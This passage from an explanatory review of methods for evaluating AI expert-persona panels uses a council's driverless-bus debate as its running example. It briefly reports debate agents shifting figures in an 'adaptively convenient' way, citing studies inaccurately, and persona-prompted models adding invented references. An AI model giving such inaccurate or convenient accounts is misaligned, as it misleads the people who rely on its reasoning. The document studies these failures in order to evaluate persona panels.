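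The gain in readability was also only weakly correlated with the variance in stance that the strategy preserved (rank correlation 0.149, not statistically significant). A recognizable role therefore doesn't mean that an agent holds a distinct position. The classifier also cannot show whether agents on the same side have different reasons, because it would identify their roles equally well if they differed only in vocabulary.

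People can also guess which role wrote each text, and they may be better at it than judge models. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a role-recognition test on which the best model judge reached about 69% accuracy and people about 91%. One bus debate is too little material for either, because a reader who matches three texts to three roles at random gets all of them right one time in six. The staff would need several debates, and they should record which roles the readers confuse. If readers keep mistaking the analyst for the technologist, the two personas probably overlap.

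### When style passes for substance

Konnelly and colleagues studied personas meant only to produce a particular writing style. They had ten models play eight types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in conversations with customer-service agents. One version of each persona used adjectives and sample phrases, while the other specified how often the customer should hedge, ask questions, use filler words and so on.

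To measure whether the personas wrote differently, the researchers broke each customer's text into sequences of two to four characters and calculated how similar every pair of conversations was. Their score is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more similar than two by different personas, so 0.5 means the personas are indistinguishable. Specifying rates raised the score from 0.449 to 0.636 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.565 to 0.670 for Claude Opus 5, but it stayed at about 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each persona went through every scenario once, so only conversations by different personas could share a scenario and its vocabulary, which probably explains the scores below 0.5.

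A second measure compared the personas' intended ranking on each feature with their actual ranking. This rank correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.57 for GPT-5 mini. However, the models often met their targets mechanically, repeating "Thank you so much!" for politeness and starting a sentence with "um" for hesitation. Konnelly and colleagues point out that neither measure assesses whether what the customer says is appropriate.

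An expert panel can have the same problem. Compare two invented messages from the bus panel's ethicist:

- "Fairness and dignity must guide us as we embrace this transition responsibly."
- "The number 14 passes two schools, and nobody has asked the parents whether it may run without a driver."

The first message contains no argument about buses, but a classifier trained on text by typical ethicists would easily label it as an ethicist's. The same classifier might well attribute the second message, which raises a specific problem of consent, to a transport planner.

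The customer-service results suggest that plain-spoken experts are particularly likely to go unrecognised. The "tech-savvy expert", who mainly left out hedges and filler, was recognised no more often than chance across models. Personas were also easier to tell apart in longer conversations, so a talkative technologist may seem to have a clearer perspective than a brief ethicist.

### Speaker attribution in simulated meetings

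Fadel and colleagues trained their classifier on the agents' own texts, so any consistent quirk can raise the score. Merrill and Srivastava instead trained classifiers on statements by real judges, school board members and councillors, then applied the classifiers to agents imitating those people.

Besides testing whether each simulated turn could pass as the intended speaker's, as described earlier, they asked which of all the speakers had most likely produced it. Speaker attribution accuracy is the share of turns for which the classifier names the intended person:

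$$\text{SAA} = \frac{\text{turns attributed to the intended speaker}}{\text{all simulated turns}}.$$

Accuracy in identifying the intended speaker was only 11% to 20% with prompts alone and 20% to 33% after further training on the transcripts, averaged over the three institutions. A random guess among seven school board members would be right 14% of the time. Many turns were evidently plausible for the intended speaker but equally so for someone else. For example, "We need to see the costs before we vote" could come from almost any councillor.

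Merrill and Srivastava also compared attribution accuracy in the first and last tenth of each meeting. With prompts alone, it fell by as much as 18 percentage points, though for one model it hardly changed. After training, the change ranged from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 10.

Human readers noticed little of this. When crowdworkers saw a real and a simulated excerpt side by side, they picked out the real one 45.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The excerpts had four turns each, so the test measured whether a passage sounded like a meeting, not whether each speaker sounded like the right person. Similarly, a council that finds its panel's transcript convincing has learned little about whether the ethicist's perspective appears in it.

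Training classifiers this way requires many real texts from each speaker. No such texts exist for the council's three invented experts, so checking their output requires another standard, such as a list of points each expert should raise.

### Expected considerations and probe questions

The staff should write this list before they read the transcript, or they will be tempted to include whatever the agents mentioned. A reader must be able to mark each entry present or absent. "Whether pedestrians agreed to share the road with driverless buses" is specific enough, but "fairness" is too vague.

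The staff can also use this list to measure uptake. For each requirement of a task, *PersonaCUABench* records separately whether the user raised it, whether the agent engaged with it and whether the result met it. The staff can record the same three steps for each consideration on the list.

Probe questions add information about timing. Abdulhai and colleagues have a model write $K$ questions about the persona and derive the correct answers $a_k$ from the persona text. After each turn $t$, they infer the answer $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ from the conversation so far. The score is the share of answers that match:

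$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{a}_{t,k} \text{ matches } a_k\big].$$

For the ethicist, the questions could be what to find out first about a change, whether it matters that the people at risk had a say, and whether a benefit to the average resident is enough. If the inferred answers match on all three after round 1, on two after round 2 and on one after round 3, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The average doesn't show the decline, so the staff should look at each round separately.

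They could also ask a copy of the ethicist the same questions outside the discussion. Asking them in the discussion would spoil the check, because a question about consent reminds every agent of consent. The copy can answer from the persona in its prompt, so correct answers prove little unless they are compared with the transcript. If the copy answers correctly but the transcript no longer supports the answer, the agent could still apply the perspective but has stopped bringing it up. An instruction to restate its main concern might then be enough. If the copy also answers wrongly, the conversation has probably overridden the persona.

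### Removing or swapping a persona

All the checks so far examine text the panel has already produced. They cannot show that the persona caused it, since a model without a persona might also have mentioned the drivers' jobs. The staff can only test this by changing the persona and running the debate again.

In a removal test, one agent loses its persona and everything else stays the same. In a swap test, the agent gets a different persona instead. Li, Wang and colleagues used both on a small model that predicts how people answer survey questions about their finances. On 20,000 questions, its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points higher with the respondent's profile than without any profile, and 4.8 points higher than with someone else's. The wrong profile was worse than none, which shows that the model used the profile's content. A removal test alone could not rule out the possibility that any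 extra text would have changed the answers.

The gains were small partly because many of the answers were easy to predict. Choosing the most common answer to each question was right 71.8% of the time on the full test, compared with 74.6% for the model. Similarly, a panel may raise obvious considerations under any persona and a few others only under the right one.

Merrill and Srivastava ran a removal test on generated speech by taking the speaker's profile out of the prompt. Without the profile, models without further training imitated the speakers much worse and often lapsed into generic summaries. Models with further training depended less on the prompt because they had already learned the speakers' habits, which a removal test does not take away.

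For the bus panel, the staff could run ten debates with the ethicist's persona and ten in which that agent receives only the question. Suppose pedestrians' consent comes up in nine debates with the persona and two without it, while drivers' jobs come up in ten with it and nine without. The difference for consent is very unlikely to be luck, so the persona adds that point, but the panel would discuss drivers' jobs anyway. The staff could conclude almost nothing if a point came up in six debates with the persona and four without it, or if they compared only a single rerun.

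Researchers should count considerations in the whole debate as well as in the ethicist's messages, because another agent may take up a point after the ethicist drops it. Ten more runs with a finance director in place of the ethicist would show whether any third persona would have prompted the other agents to mention consent. If the panel uses different models, rotating them among the roles, as recommended earlier, also works as a swap test.

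### A full check of the bus debate

The staff can combine several of these checks in an afternoon. The results below are invented.

1. Before the debate, the staff write down three considerations that they expect from each expert.
2. They run the panel and save each agent's first answer and final statement. They then run three agents without personas under the same rules and save their final statements as a baseline.
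3. They remove names, job titles and phrases such as "from an ethical standpoint" from these nine texts, and shuffle them.
4. Two colleagues who did not write the personas receive the texts and the nine considerations, in mixed order and without the experts' names. Working separately, they mark each consideration as present or absent in each text, and note any other reasons they find. A general phrase such as "social impacts" does not count.
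5. The readers then guess which expert wrote each of the panel's final statements.
6. They settle their disagreements and check the panel's summary against the same list.

The table shows whether each consideration appeared in the texts of the expert who should have raised it.

| Expert | Expected consideration | First answer | Final statement | Baseline agents that raised it | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
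| Technologist | Software in snow | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Technologist | Overnight charging at the depot | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Technologist | Delivery of enough buses by 2030 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Analyst | Coal power on the local grid | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Analyst | Emissions from making batteries | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 | No |
| Analyst | Scrapping diesel buses early | Yes | No | 0 of 3 | No |
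| Ethicist | Drivers' jobs | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Ethicist | Pedestrians' consent | Yes | No | 0 of 3 | No |
| Ethicist | Risk to the districts that get the buses first | No | No | 0 of 3 | No |

The readers each made 81 marks and agreed on 72 of them, or 89%. One reader marked "present" 25 times and the other 24 times, so the agreement expected by chance is $(25 \times 24 + 56 \times 57)/81^2 = 0.58$. Kappa is $(0.89 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) = 0.74$, which is high enough to use the table. If it had been much lower, the staff would have needed to reword the considerations.

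Both readers also identified all three experts correctly. The ethicist was easy to identify because its final statement mentioned "dignity" and "a just transition". But the only expected consideration left in that statement was drivers' jobs, which all three baseline agents also raised, so judging by the final statement alone, the ethicist persona added nothing from the list.

The ethicist's first answer raised pedestrians' consent, which no baseline agent mentioned, so the persona probably worked and the point disappeared in later rounds. Rewriting the persona would therefore be the wrong remedy. The staff should first run a solo reference to see whether the ethicist also drops the point there. The same applies to the analyst's point about scrapping diesel buses. The risk to particular districts never came up, so for that point the staff should check the persona, which doesn't mention districts.

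The readers' extra notes matter too. One reader noted that the technologist's final statement warned that somebody could hack the buses. The staff had not thought of this, so a score based only on their list would not have included it.

The summary contains five of the nine considerations, with all three from the technologist and one from each of the others. It also has the sentence "Ethical concerns should be addressed", which does not count because it doesn't mention a specific concern. The staff then look for the source of each claim in the summary and find a promise of retraining for drivers, which no agent proposed. They delete the promise and use the agents' own texts to restore the missing points about batteries, diesel buses and consent, noting that two of these appeared only in the first answers.

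## What a panel does to the group's conclusions

Even if the summary includes every expected consideration, the council still needs to know how much weight to give the panel's conclusion. When questions have correct answers, researchers can count how often a panel is right. Nobody can mark a recommendation about the buses right or wrong, so for contested questions, researchers have changed a panel's members to see whether its conclusion changes, and have measured how well the agents' reasons fit their preferences.

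### Two ethics panels, one verdict

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built a debate system called ADEPT and tried it on a hospital dilemma. In the scenario, 58 patients will need a ventilator within three days and only 32 machines are available. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's o3 model, wrote opening statements and rebuttals and then voted in secret for one of four rules:

1. Give the ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if its user's outlook worsens.
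2. Rank patients by their chance of survival, and settle ties for the last ventilator with a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and front-line staff.
3. Allocate once by chance of survival, and never take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.
4. Follow the first rule, with extra points for essential workers.

The personas were much more detailed than those on the bus panel. Each listed a guiding principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding and "forbidden moves", which are arguments the agent should avoid. Zohny ran the debate twice and replaced two of the six personas for the second run.

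| Persona | Vote in the first debate | Vote in the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Consequentialist (judges by outcomes) | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Virtue ethicist (judges by character) | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Rule 2 | – |
| Care ethicist | Rule 2 | – |
| Deontologist (judges by duties) | – | Rule 3 |
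| Legal arbiter | – | Rule 2 |

Rule 2 won by four votes to two in both debates, but for different reasons. In the first, its supporters argued that moving ventilators discriminates against disabled patients, comes close to intentional killing and destroys families' trust in the staff. In the second, the legal arbiter argued that no English authority supports withdrawing treatment from one patient for another's benefit, and the consequentialist now counted lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust against Rule 1.

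Zohny's abstract reports that the new members changed the final positions of four continuing personas, but only three of the four voted differently across the two debates. The disability-rights advocate chose rule 2 in both. The debates were separate runs, so none of the four changed its vote during a debate. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny's plain-language account, describes the nurse as flipping its vote after the legal adviser explained the consequences of withdrawal, but the nurse in the second debate had never voted for rule 1.

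The legal argument may well have caused the difference, but two runs are too few to establish this. If the nurse chose rule 1 in half of all runs, whoever else was on the panel, its votes in any two runs would differ half the time. The consequentialist's figures also changed between debates. In the first, it estimated that rule 1 would save six to nine more people than fixed allocation. In the second, it estimated that choosing rule 2 would lose under 2% of direct survivors, which is about one person even if all 58 patients lived. Zohny calls this reasoning "adaptively convenient" and found that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately.

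The two debates show that a detailed persona doesn't fix an agent's vote and that a rule can win for quite different reasons, but not that rule 2 is a robust choice. Zohny acknowledges that o3, the model used for both panels, may simply favour options that seem fair and uncontroversial. A better test would run each panel perhaps 20 times and include a panel without personas. If agents without personas also chose rule 2 nearly every time, the agreement between the two panels would add little support for it.

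The agents' confidence is no substitute for such a test. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a larger study of moral debates between pairs of agents with demographic and personality personas, found that confidence typically rose during a debate. It also reports that appeals to emotion and credibility became less frequent, which it interprets as a shift to more reasoned argument. That may be right, but moral questions have no answer key for checking whether the agents' confidence was justified.

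### The Deliberative Reason Index

Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which needs no answer key. It measures whether people who view the considerations similarly also rank the policies similarly. The index comes from political science, where researchers have validated it on 19 citizens' assemblies.

Each participant rates the considerations and ranks the policies, before and after the discussion. For every pair of participants $i$ and $j$, the researcher computes two Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two people's answers. A correlation of 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse order. One correlation compares the pair's considerations, $C_i$ and $C_j$, and the other their preferences, $P_i$ and $P_j$. The index is

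$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\big|\rho_s(C_i, C_j) - \rho_s(P_i, P_j)\big|,$$

where $n_p$ is the number of pairs. Suppose the three bus agents rate 20 statements and rank five plans, with these invented results:

| Pair | Correlation of considerations | Correlation of preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologist and analyst | -0.1 | -0.3 | 0.2 |
| Technologist and ethicist | 0.0 | -0.3 | 0.3 |
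| Analyst and ethicist | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The gaps add up to 1.1, so the index is $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}(1.1) = 0.27$. The analyst and the ethicist lower it the most, because they rank the plans similarly for almost unrelated reasons. The technologist disagrees with both about the plans but lowers the index less, because its considerations also differ from theirs.

The formula for the index allows scores from -3 to 1, because two correlations can differ by as much as 2. Flechtner incorrectly gives the minimum as -1.

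A rising index can mean that a council is losing the separate perspectives it was set up to provide. Suppose the ethicist comes to rate the analyst's points about coal more highly, and the correlation between their considerations rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If nothing else changes, the index rises to 0.53, whether the ethicist has learned something about the grid or has stopped considering the drivers and copied the analyst. Three agents with identical answers would score the maximum of 1. Flechtner therefore reports the groups' starting diversity alongside the index.

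### Model groups compared with citizens' assemblies

Flechtner's benchmark covers 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, health care and town planning. It ran groups of five agents in 11 configurations of recent models, such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two configurations mixed models from different companies. With three sets of instructions and five repeats of each combination, there were 1,980 runs. In a third of them, the agents answered a questionnaire twice without any discussion, to show how much their answers would change anyway. In the other 1,320, the agents talked for two rounds, with either a short instruction to deliberate or a longer one that asked for respect, reasons and engagement with other views.

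| Measure | Model groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Average distance between members at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Gain in the index, longer instruction | 0.029 | 0.099 |

The first row shows an automated score for justification, respect and engagement with opposing positions. The human figure comes from a separate event, a Europe-wide deliberative poll. The agents scored almost as high as people, and their scores varied much less from one discussion to the next.

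The gain in shared reasoning was small and uncertain. It was significant in one statistical test, but its 95% confidence interval, from -0.004 to 0.076, includes zero. The gain was about 30% of the human gain, but this ratio is approximate because the human interval is also wide, from 0.026 to 0.196. With the short instruction, the gain was not reliably different from zero.

The average also combines topics with very different results. The index rose by about 0.24 on the replacement of a bridge in Fremantle, but it fell on Swiss health care and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner suggests that discussion helps most where considerations point fairly clearly to a policy, though with only 12 topics this is a reasonable guess at best. In the bus plan, whether the depot can charge the fleet resembles the bridge question, while whether pedestrians must consent to the buses resembles the begging debate.

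The transcripts suggest that polite discussion changed so little because the agents seldom defended incompatible positions. They acknowledged one another and built elaborate policy frameworks, but when they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of one position. Mixing model families raised the starting distance to about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

### Adding diversity with personas

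Flechtner's pilot tested whether personas built from citizens' survey answers would help, using 60 deliberations on three topics with two models. The personas raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. Its estimated change of -0.058 was not statistically significant.

The two parts of the index changed differently among the agents. Their agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, close to the 0.077 rise in the human assemblies. Their agreement on preferences stayed flat, while in the human assemblies it rose by 0.104.

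Flechtner's conclusion that the agents adjusted their considerations to fit their preferences, the reverse of the human order, goes further than the data support. If each agent had done this, the gaps between the two correlations should have shrunk and the index should have risen. A simpler explanation is that the personas named policies to support, and the agents had to keep to their personas. An agent following such instructions can concede a point about coal but has little freedom to change its ranking.

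The sample is also small. Under the usual assumptions, an estimate of -0.058 with the reported p-value of 0.456 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly -0.21 to +0.09. The pilot's results therefore fit either a considerable loss or a gain nearly as large as the human one. The pilot gives good evidence that personas widen the starting range, but almost none about whether they help or harm shared reasoning.

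### Should a panel behave like a citizens' assembly?

Comparing the panel to a human assembly is fair if the council wants it to deliberate on residents' behalf. An assembly's decision carries weight partly because people with different views have reasoned their way to it together. Agents that start with similar views, or keep their rankings because a prompt told them to, haven't reasoned from different views to a shared decision, even if the transcript sounds respectful.

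That standard is less suitable if the council only wants a list of objections before it deliberates. The council may then prefer an ethicist that holds its position to one that changes its position as a citizen would. Flechtner similarly distinguishes between a tool, whose output people weigh for themselves, and an "epistemic agent", whose contributions count as reasoning in their own right. The results are evidence against using a panel as an epistemic agent, but mostly don't affect the case for using it as a tool.

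Human convergence isn't always a sign of good reasoning either, since people also give in to social pressure. The index measures only a pattern in questionnaire answers, and Flechtner acknowledges that it omits power and forms of communication other than argument. Members of real assemblies typically hear from experts and have days to think, whereas the agents had two rounds. A longer process might have changed the agents' answers more, although the earlier evidence on long discussions gives little reason to expect that it would have improved them.

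### Questions with correct answers

Some of the council's questions have correct answers, such as how many chargers the depot's power supply can support. For these, a panel is worth using only if it is more accurate than a method that takes less compute.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tests whether diversity among agents makes debate more accurate. It uses 23 open models, all but one with at most 35 billion parameters, because small models still make enough mistakes for debate to correct. In the basic debate, three agents answer in each of three rounds, for a total of nine answers. In the control, one model also answers nine times, but without discussion, and the most common answer wins.

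| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine separate answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| General knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Claims in biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 51.8% |

Debate looks useful compared with a single agent, but it has no advantage over the vote and uses 3.4 times as many tokens because every agent rereads the others' text. This agrees with Choi and colleagues' finding that a vote over first answers accounts for most of the benefit of debate. Essays can't be put to a vote, so for the biographies, Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from nine written separately.

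Debate corrected some mistakes, changing about 7.6% of the agents' answers from wrong to right, but it also changed 4.0% from right to wrong. Voting on the same number of answers worked as well as debate. In ten teams that mixed models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after the first one and then stayed level, which is another reason to keep a panel's discussion short.

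Mixing models did not make debate more accurate than a vote. Averaged over 80 teams of three different models, debate reached 88.4% accuracy, and a vote over the same models' separate answers reached 89.4%. Accuracy depended on how strong the members were, and adding more model families brought no further benefit. A council can still mix models to widen the range of objections, but debate between them shouldn't be expected to calculate the number of chargers more reliably.

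A technical fault made debate look weaker than it was. Long debates exceeded the limit set on how much text five of the models could read at once, so those models returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. In one matched comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers raised the limit and by 0.06 points afterwards. The council's staff should check long transcripts for empty or cut-off messages before concluding that an expert had nothing to say.

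### The cost of wearing a persona

The last column of the table shows that personas made debate less accurate on every task. Ferreira and colleagues then tested whether the differences between the personas were to blame. They had written 50 eccentric reasoning styles, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and measured how varied each possible team of three was. For a team whose personas have pairwise similarities $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the model's own representation, the score is the determinant of the similarity table:

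$$D = 1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2.$$

$D$ is 0 for three identical personas and 1 for three unrelated ones. If all three similarities are 0.9, $D$ is 0.03, and if they are all 0.2, it is 0.90. The researchers ran 11 teams for every model, from the one with the most similar personas to the one with the most varied. The table compares the two extremes with a debate without personas.

| Task | Three nearly identical personas | Three very different personas |
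|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | -4.3 points | -2.7 points |
| General knowledge | -4.2 points | -1.3 points |
| Commonsense questions | -7.3 points | -4.4 points |

The nearly identical teams did worst, so diversity can't explain the loss. Ferreira and colleagues call this loss a "persona tax". They suggest that playing any role uses capacity a small model needs to solve the problem, and that similar personas lead all three agents to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

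The second half of that explanation fits poorly with another result. If varied personas made agents err in different ways, their first answers should have disagreed more often, but disagreement did not change along the ladder. The content of the personas may matter more than their variety. The most similar trios were made up of evaluators who each judge everything by a single measure, which may be a bad way for even one agent to answer commonsense questions. The effects of individual personas differed by as much as 21 points. The experiment had no team with three copies of a harmless persona, which would have shown whether redundancy itself does damage.

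These personas also described odd ways of thinking, which makes them very different from a transport technologist asked about chargers. The loss shrank as models became more capable. With the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, the most varied persona teams beat the vote by four points on general knowledge and two on commonsense questions. Although this is only one model, the result is a reason not to assume that the models a council would use today would show the same loss.

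### When an expert prompt helps

The effect of an expert label on a single model has varied widely in the experiments described so far. Newer results and some details from older ones help explain when the label is useful.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested expert personas on tasks with correct answers. The personas did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the persona. More precise expertise didn't reliably help. When Gemma-2-27B played very narrow specialists, such as an expert in one ancient civilisation for a history question, it did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

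On open questions, whether an expert role helps depends on the type of question. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and a second model scored the answers from 1 to 5. With their best method of choosing a role, depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average score. With a role, answers scored slightly higher on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). The differences are small and come from one small model, but they suggest asking the bus technologist whether to approve the plan and a model with no role how the sensors work.

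Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a larger drawback to assigning a role. They took real requests in which users gave a chatbot a role and made a second version of each without it. Both versions contained the same strict, checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Across eight models, the role lowered compliance with these instructions by 17 to 30 percentage points. Expert depth rose by 18 to 20% of its scale for the four Qwen models and by 8% for GPT-5.4, but hardly changed for Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

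Ji and colleagues also report that personas led to more unsupported detail, such as invented references, but the effect was small. The score for avoiding such detail changed by less than 2.5% of its scale for every model and rose slightly for two. The drop in compliance matters more for a panel, because its discussion rules are also instructions. An ethicist persona that writes in the style of a professional memo may ignore a request to name the fact that changed its view. The experiment didn't test such rules, so staff should check compliance in a trial run.

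### Different experts or the same one five times

If a label changes an agent's style more than its knowledge, a panel of different experts might reach the same conclusion as a panel of identical ones. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) came close to testing this. They had agents estimate quantities by the Delphi method, with an anonymous summary between rounds. Most of their questions concerned cybersecurity, such as the probability that an attacker can write working malware with an AI model's help.

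The usual panel had five personas, including a malware engineer, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The comparison panel had five copies of a "superforecaster", a persona defined by careful probabilistic reasoning with no particular field. The average estimates of the two panels differed by 3.0 percentage points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 on Claude Opus 4.1. Two panels of human experts who had answered the same questions differed by 16.6 points.

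The choice of experts evidently had little effect on the average. The comparison doesn't show which panel was more accurate, because these probabilities have no known true value. It also doesn't show whether the specialists gave a wider range of reasons. The gap between the two human panels is only a rough basis for comparison, because those panels consisted of different people, while both agent panels ran on one model.

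The choice of model mattered more than the persona. On a related set of questions about ransomware, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the agents read the summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while that between models stayed at 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend treating the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty. If five specialists agree closely in the final round, it may only be because they read the same summary.

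Specialists on a panel can make the same mistake, as happened with one ransomware question. The background sheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the amount paid when a victim pays, but its wording was ambiguous. On both models, four of the five experts multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000, despite their different professional backgrounds. The researchers found the problem through the agents' written reasons, and rewording the question removed most of the gap from the human estimates.

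### When agreement counts as support

Agreement between personas is hard to interpret, as an older system shows. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) had agents argue over which of two chatbot answers was better, then had a jury vote. The five jurors were an ethics professor, an environmental activist, a technology entrepreneur, a business owner and a social worker, all running on GPT-4 Turbo. On average, any two jurors voted the same way 89.5% of the time. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the personas complement without contradicting one another.

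Agreement is complementary if the agents reach the same verdict for reasons that could be wrong independently of each other, and redundant if a single error would mislead them all, as the ambiguous question about ransoms did. An agreement rate of 89.5% is compatible with either. The jurors shared a model and had all read the same debate, so they could easily have repeated the same mistakes. They could also have agreed because many of the answers were obviously better or worse. The paper doesn't report how often jurors without personas agreed, which would help interpret the rate.

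Other results from the same paper support complementarity. Jurors with personas gave written reasons that were much less alike than those of generic jurors (average similarity 0.31, compared with 0.67). Personas also raised the jury's agreement with human judgements from 81.3% to 85.1%. The gain was 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, but only 0.5 on objective ones such as coding. However, some of the difference in reasons may be vocabulary, since an activist persona will write about ecology whatever its verdict on an answer. The particular perspectives also hardly mattered, since random sets of five personas did almost as well as the chosen set (85.9%, compared with 86.1%).

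The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If pairs of jurors disagree in only 10.5% of votes, the average juror can be outvoted at most 7% of the time, which happens if every divided vote is three to two. The jury can therefore be at most seven points more accurate than its average member. But the paper reports 74.8% for a single juror with a persona and 85.1% for five, a gap of 10.3 points. Perhaps the single juror was weaker than the jury's average member, or the researchers measured agreement on different questions. Either way, the 89.5% agreement rate is weak evidence about how the jury worked.

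The council can test its own panel more directly. Suppose all three agents oppose the bus plan. The staff give each agent one new fact, ask for its verdict again without showing it the others' answers, and repeat this several times for each fact. These invented results would indicate complementary agreement:

| New fact | Technologist | Analyst | Ethicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same buses ran reliably through two winters in a colder city | Supports | Opposes | Opposes |
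| The city has a contract for wind power from 2028 | Opposes | Supports | Opposes |
| Drivers and residents approved the plan in a vote | Opposes | Opposes | Supports |

Each agent has a different objection, so the council knows it has three problems to solve. Such a panel could still score badly on the Deliberative Reason Index, because its members share a preference but not the considerations behind it. If the wind contract alone changed all three verdicts, the agents would all be making the same objection, and the council should count it once. If no fact changed any verdict, the staff should ask the same model for its view without a persona, since the three experts may only be repeating that view.

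## AI personas in human group discussions

When people join the discussion, a persona matters only if they take up what it says. Suppose the council invites twelve residents to discuss the bus plan, and none of them uses a wheelchair. A program transcribes their conversation and passes it to a language model, which looks for people affected by the plan whose concerns nobody has raised. The model then writes a persona, perhaps a wheelchair user who commutes by bus, and comments as that person: "The driver lowers the ramp for me now. Who will do it on a bus without one?" The residents decide whether to pursue the question.

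On the council's earlier panel, staff chose the personas before anyone had spoken. When the model chooses them from the transcript, it can respond to a gap in the discussion that staff didn't foresee, though it can still miss the concerns it usually misses.

### The empty chair

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built a system of this kind. They named it after a therapy technique in which an empty chair stands for an absent person. At an earlier assembly, they had watched students struggle to play the personas that organisers gave them.

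They tried the system at a three-day assembly of 19 students, who discussed how their university should reach net-zero emissions by 2026 and a zero-carbon campus by 2050. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about sustainability. No university staff or local residents took part, so the system had many missing views to find.

The students used the system for one hour, in four groups that were drafting questions for a panel of experts:

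1. For half an hour, each group discussed the experts and drafted questions while the system transcribed the conversation.
2. GPT-4o read the transcript and invented three absent stakeholders, each with a biography, an income, a job and a political leaning. At least one had to have little interest in sustainability.
3. The students read the biographies aloud and picked a stakeholder to explore.
4. The system displayed what that stakeholder disagreed with and what the conversation had left out. The prompt had told the model not to be "overly polite or positive".
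5. The group discussed whether to take these concerns into account. The facilitator could also have the model write a question for the experts from the stakeholder's point of view.

The model often created personas of small local business owners and of the maintenance staff who would have to carry out the university's plans. Students found that the biographies made abstract concerns concrete. One said of a shop owner called Tony that "he can't afford to care about it". In the survey afterwards, students agreed most strongly that the tool had sparked discussion of missing perspectives (an average of 6.16, apparently out of 7). They rated its overall usefulness 5.61 and the generated questions 5.42.

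Two groups listed questions about small businesses that closely resembled the model's. But most of the model's questions didn't make the lists, and students complained that they were too general or repeated what the group already had. The prompt probably explains part of this, because it asked for questions that were "relatively general, not too specific to the background of the stakeholder". Fulay and Roy suggest basing future personas on real community data, but deleting that instruction would be an easier first step.

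A more serious worry was that people would rely on AI to imagine others. One student feared the tool could end up "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and wanted it to list missing points without inventing a person. Other students liked the detailed biographies, and a facilitator suggested presenting the exercise openly as role-play. Fulay and Roy add that a poor persona could make a group think less of the view it represents.

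The students also reported about 0.6 to 0.7 points more empathy towards people who disagreed with them. But they had answered the first survey before the assembly began and spent the rest of the day in other discussions, so without a control group, nobody can tell how much the personas contributed.

### Personas that take turns with people

In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put 45 science and engineering undergraduates into 15 groups of three. Three persona agents and a facilitator agent, all running on GPT-4o, took part in each group from start to finish. The groups discussed an imaginary contact lens that records whatever its wearer sees. They identified the people it would affect, wrote reviews from those people's points of view, picked out the main problems and proposed solutions.

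The care persona was a social welfare student who asked whom the design would leave out. The duty-based persona was a philosophy student who stressed principles and worst cases, and the pragmatic persona was an engineering student who looked for feasible solutions. The researchers made all three personas undergraduates so that the student participants would challenge them instead of deferring to them as experts.

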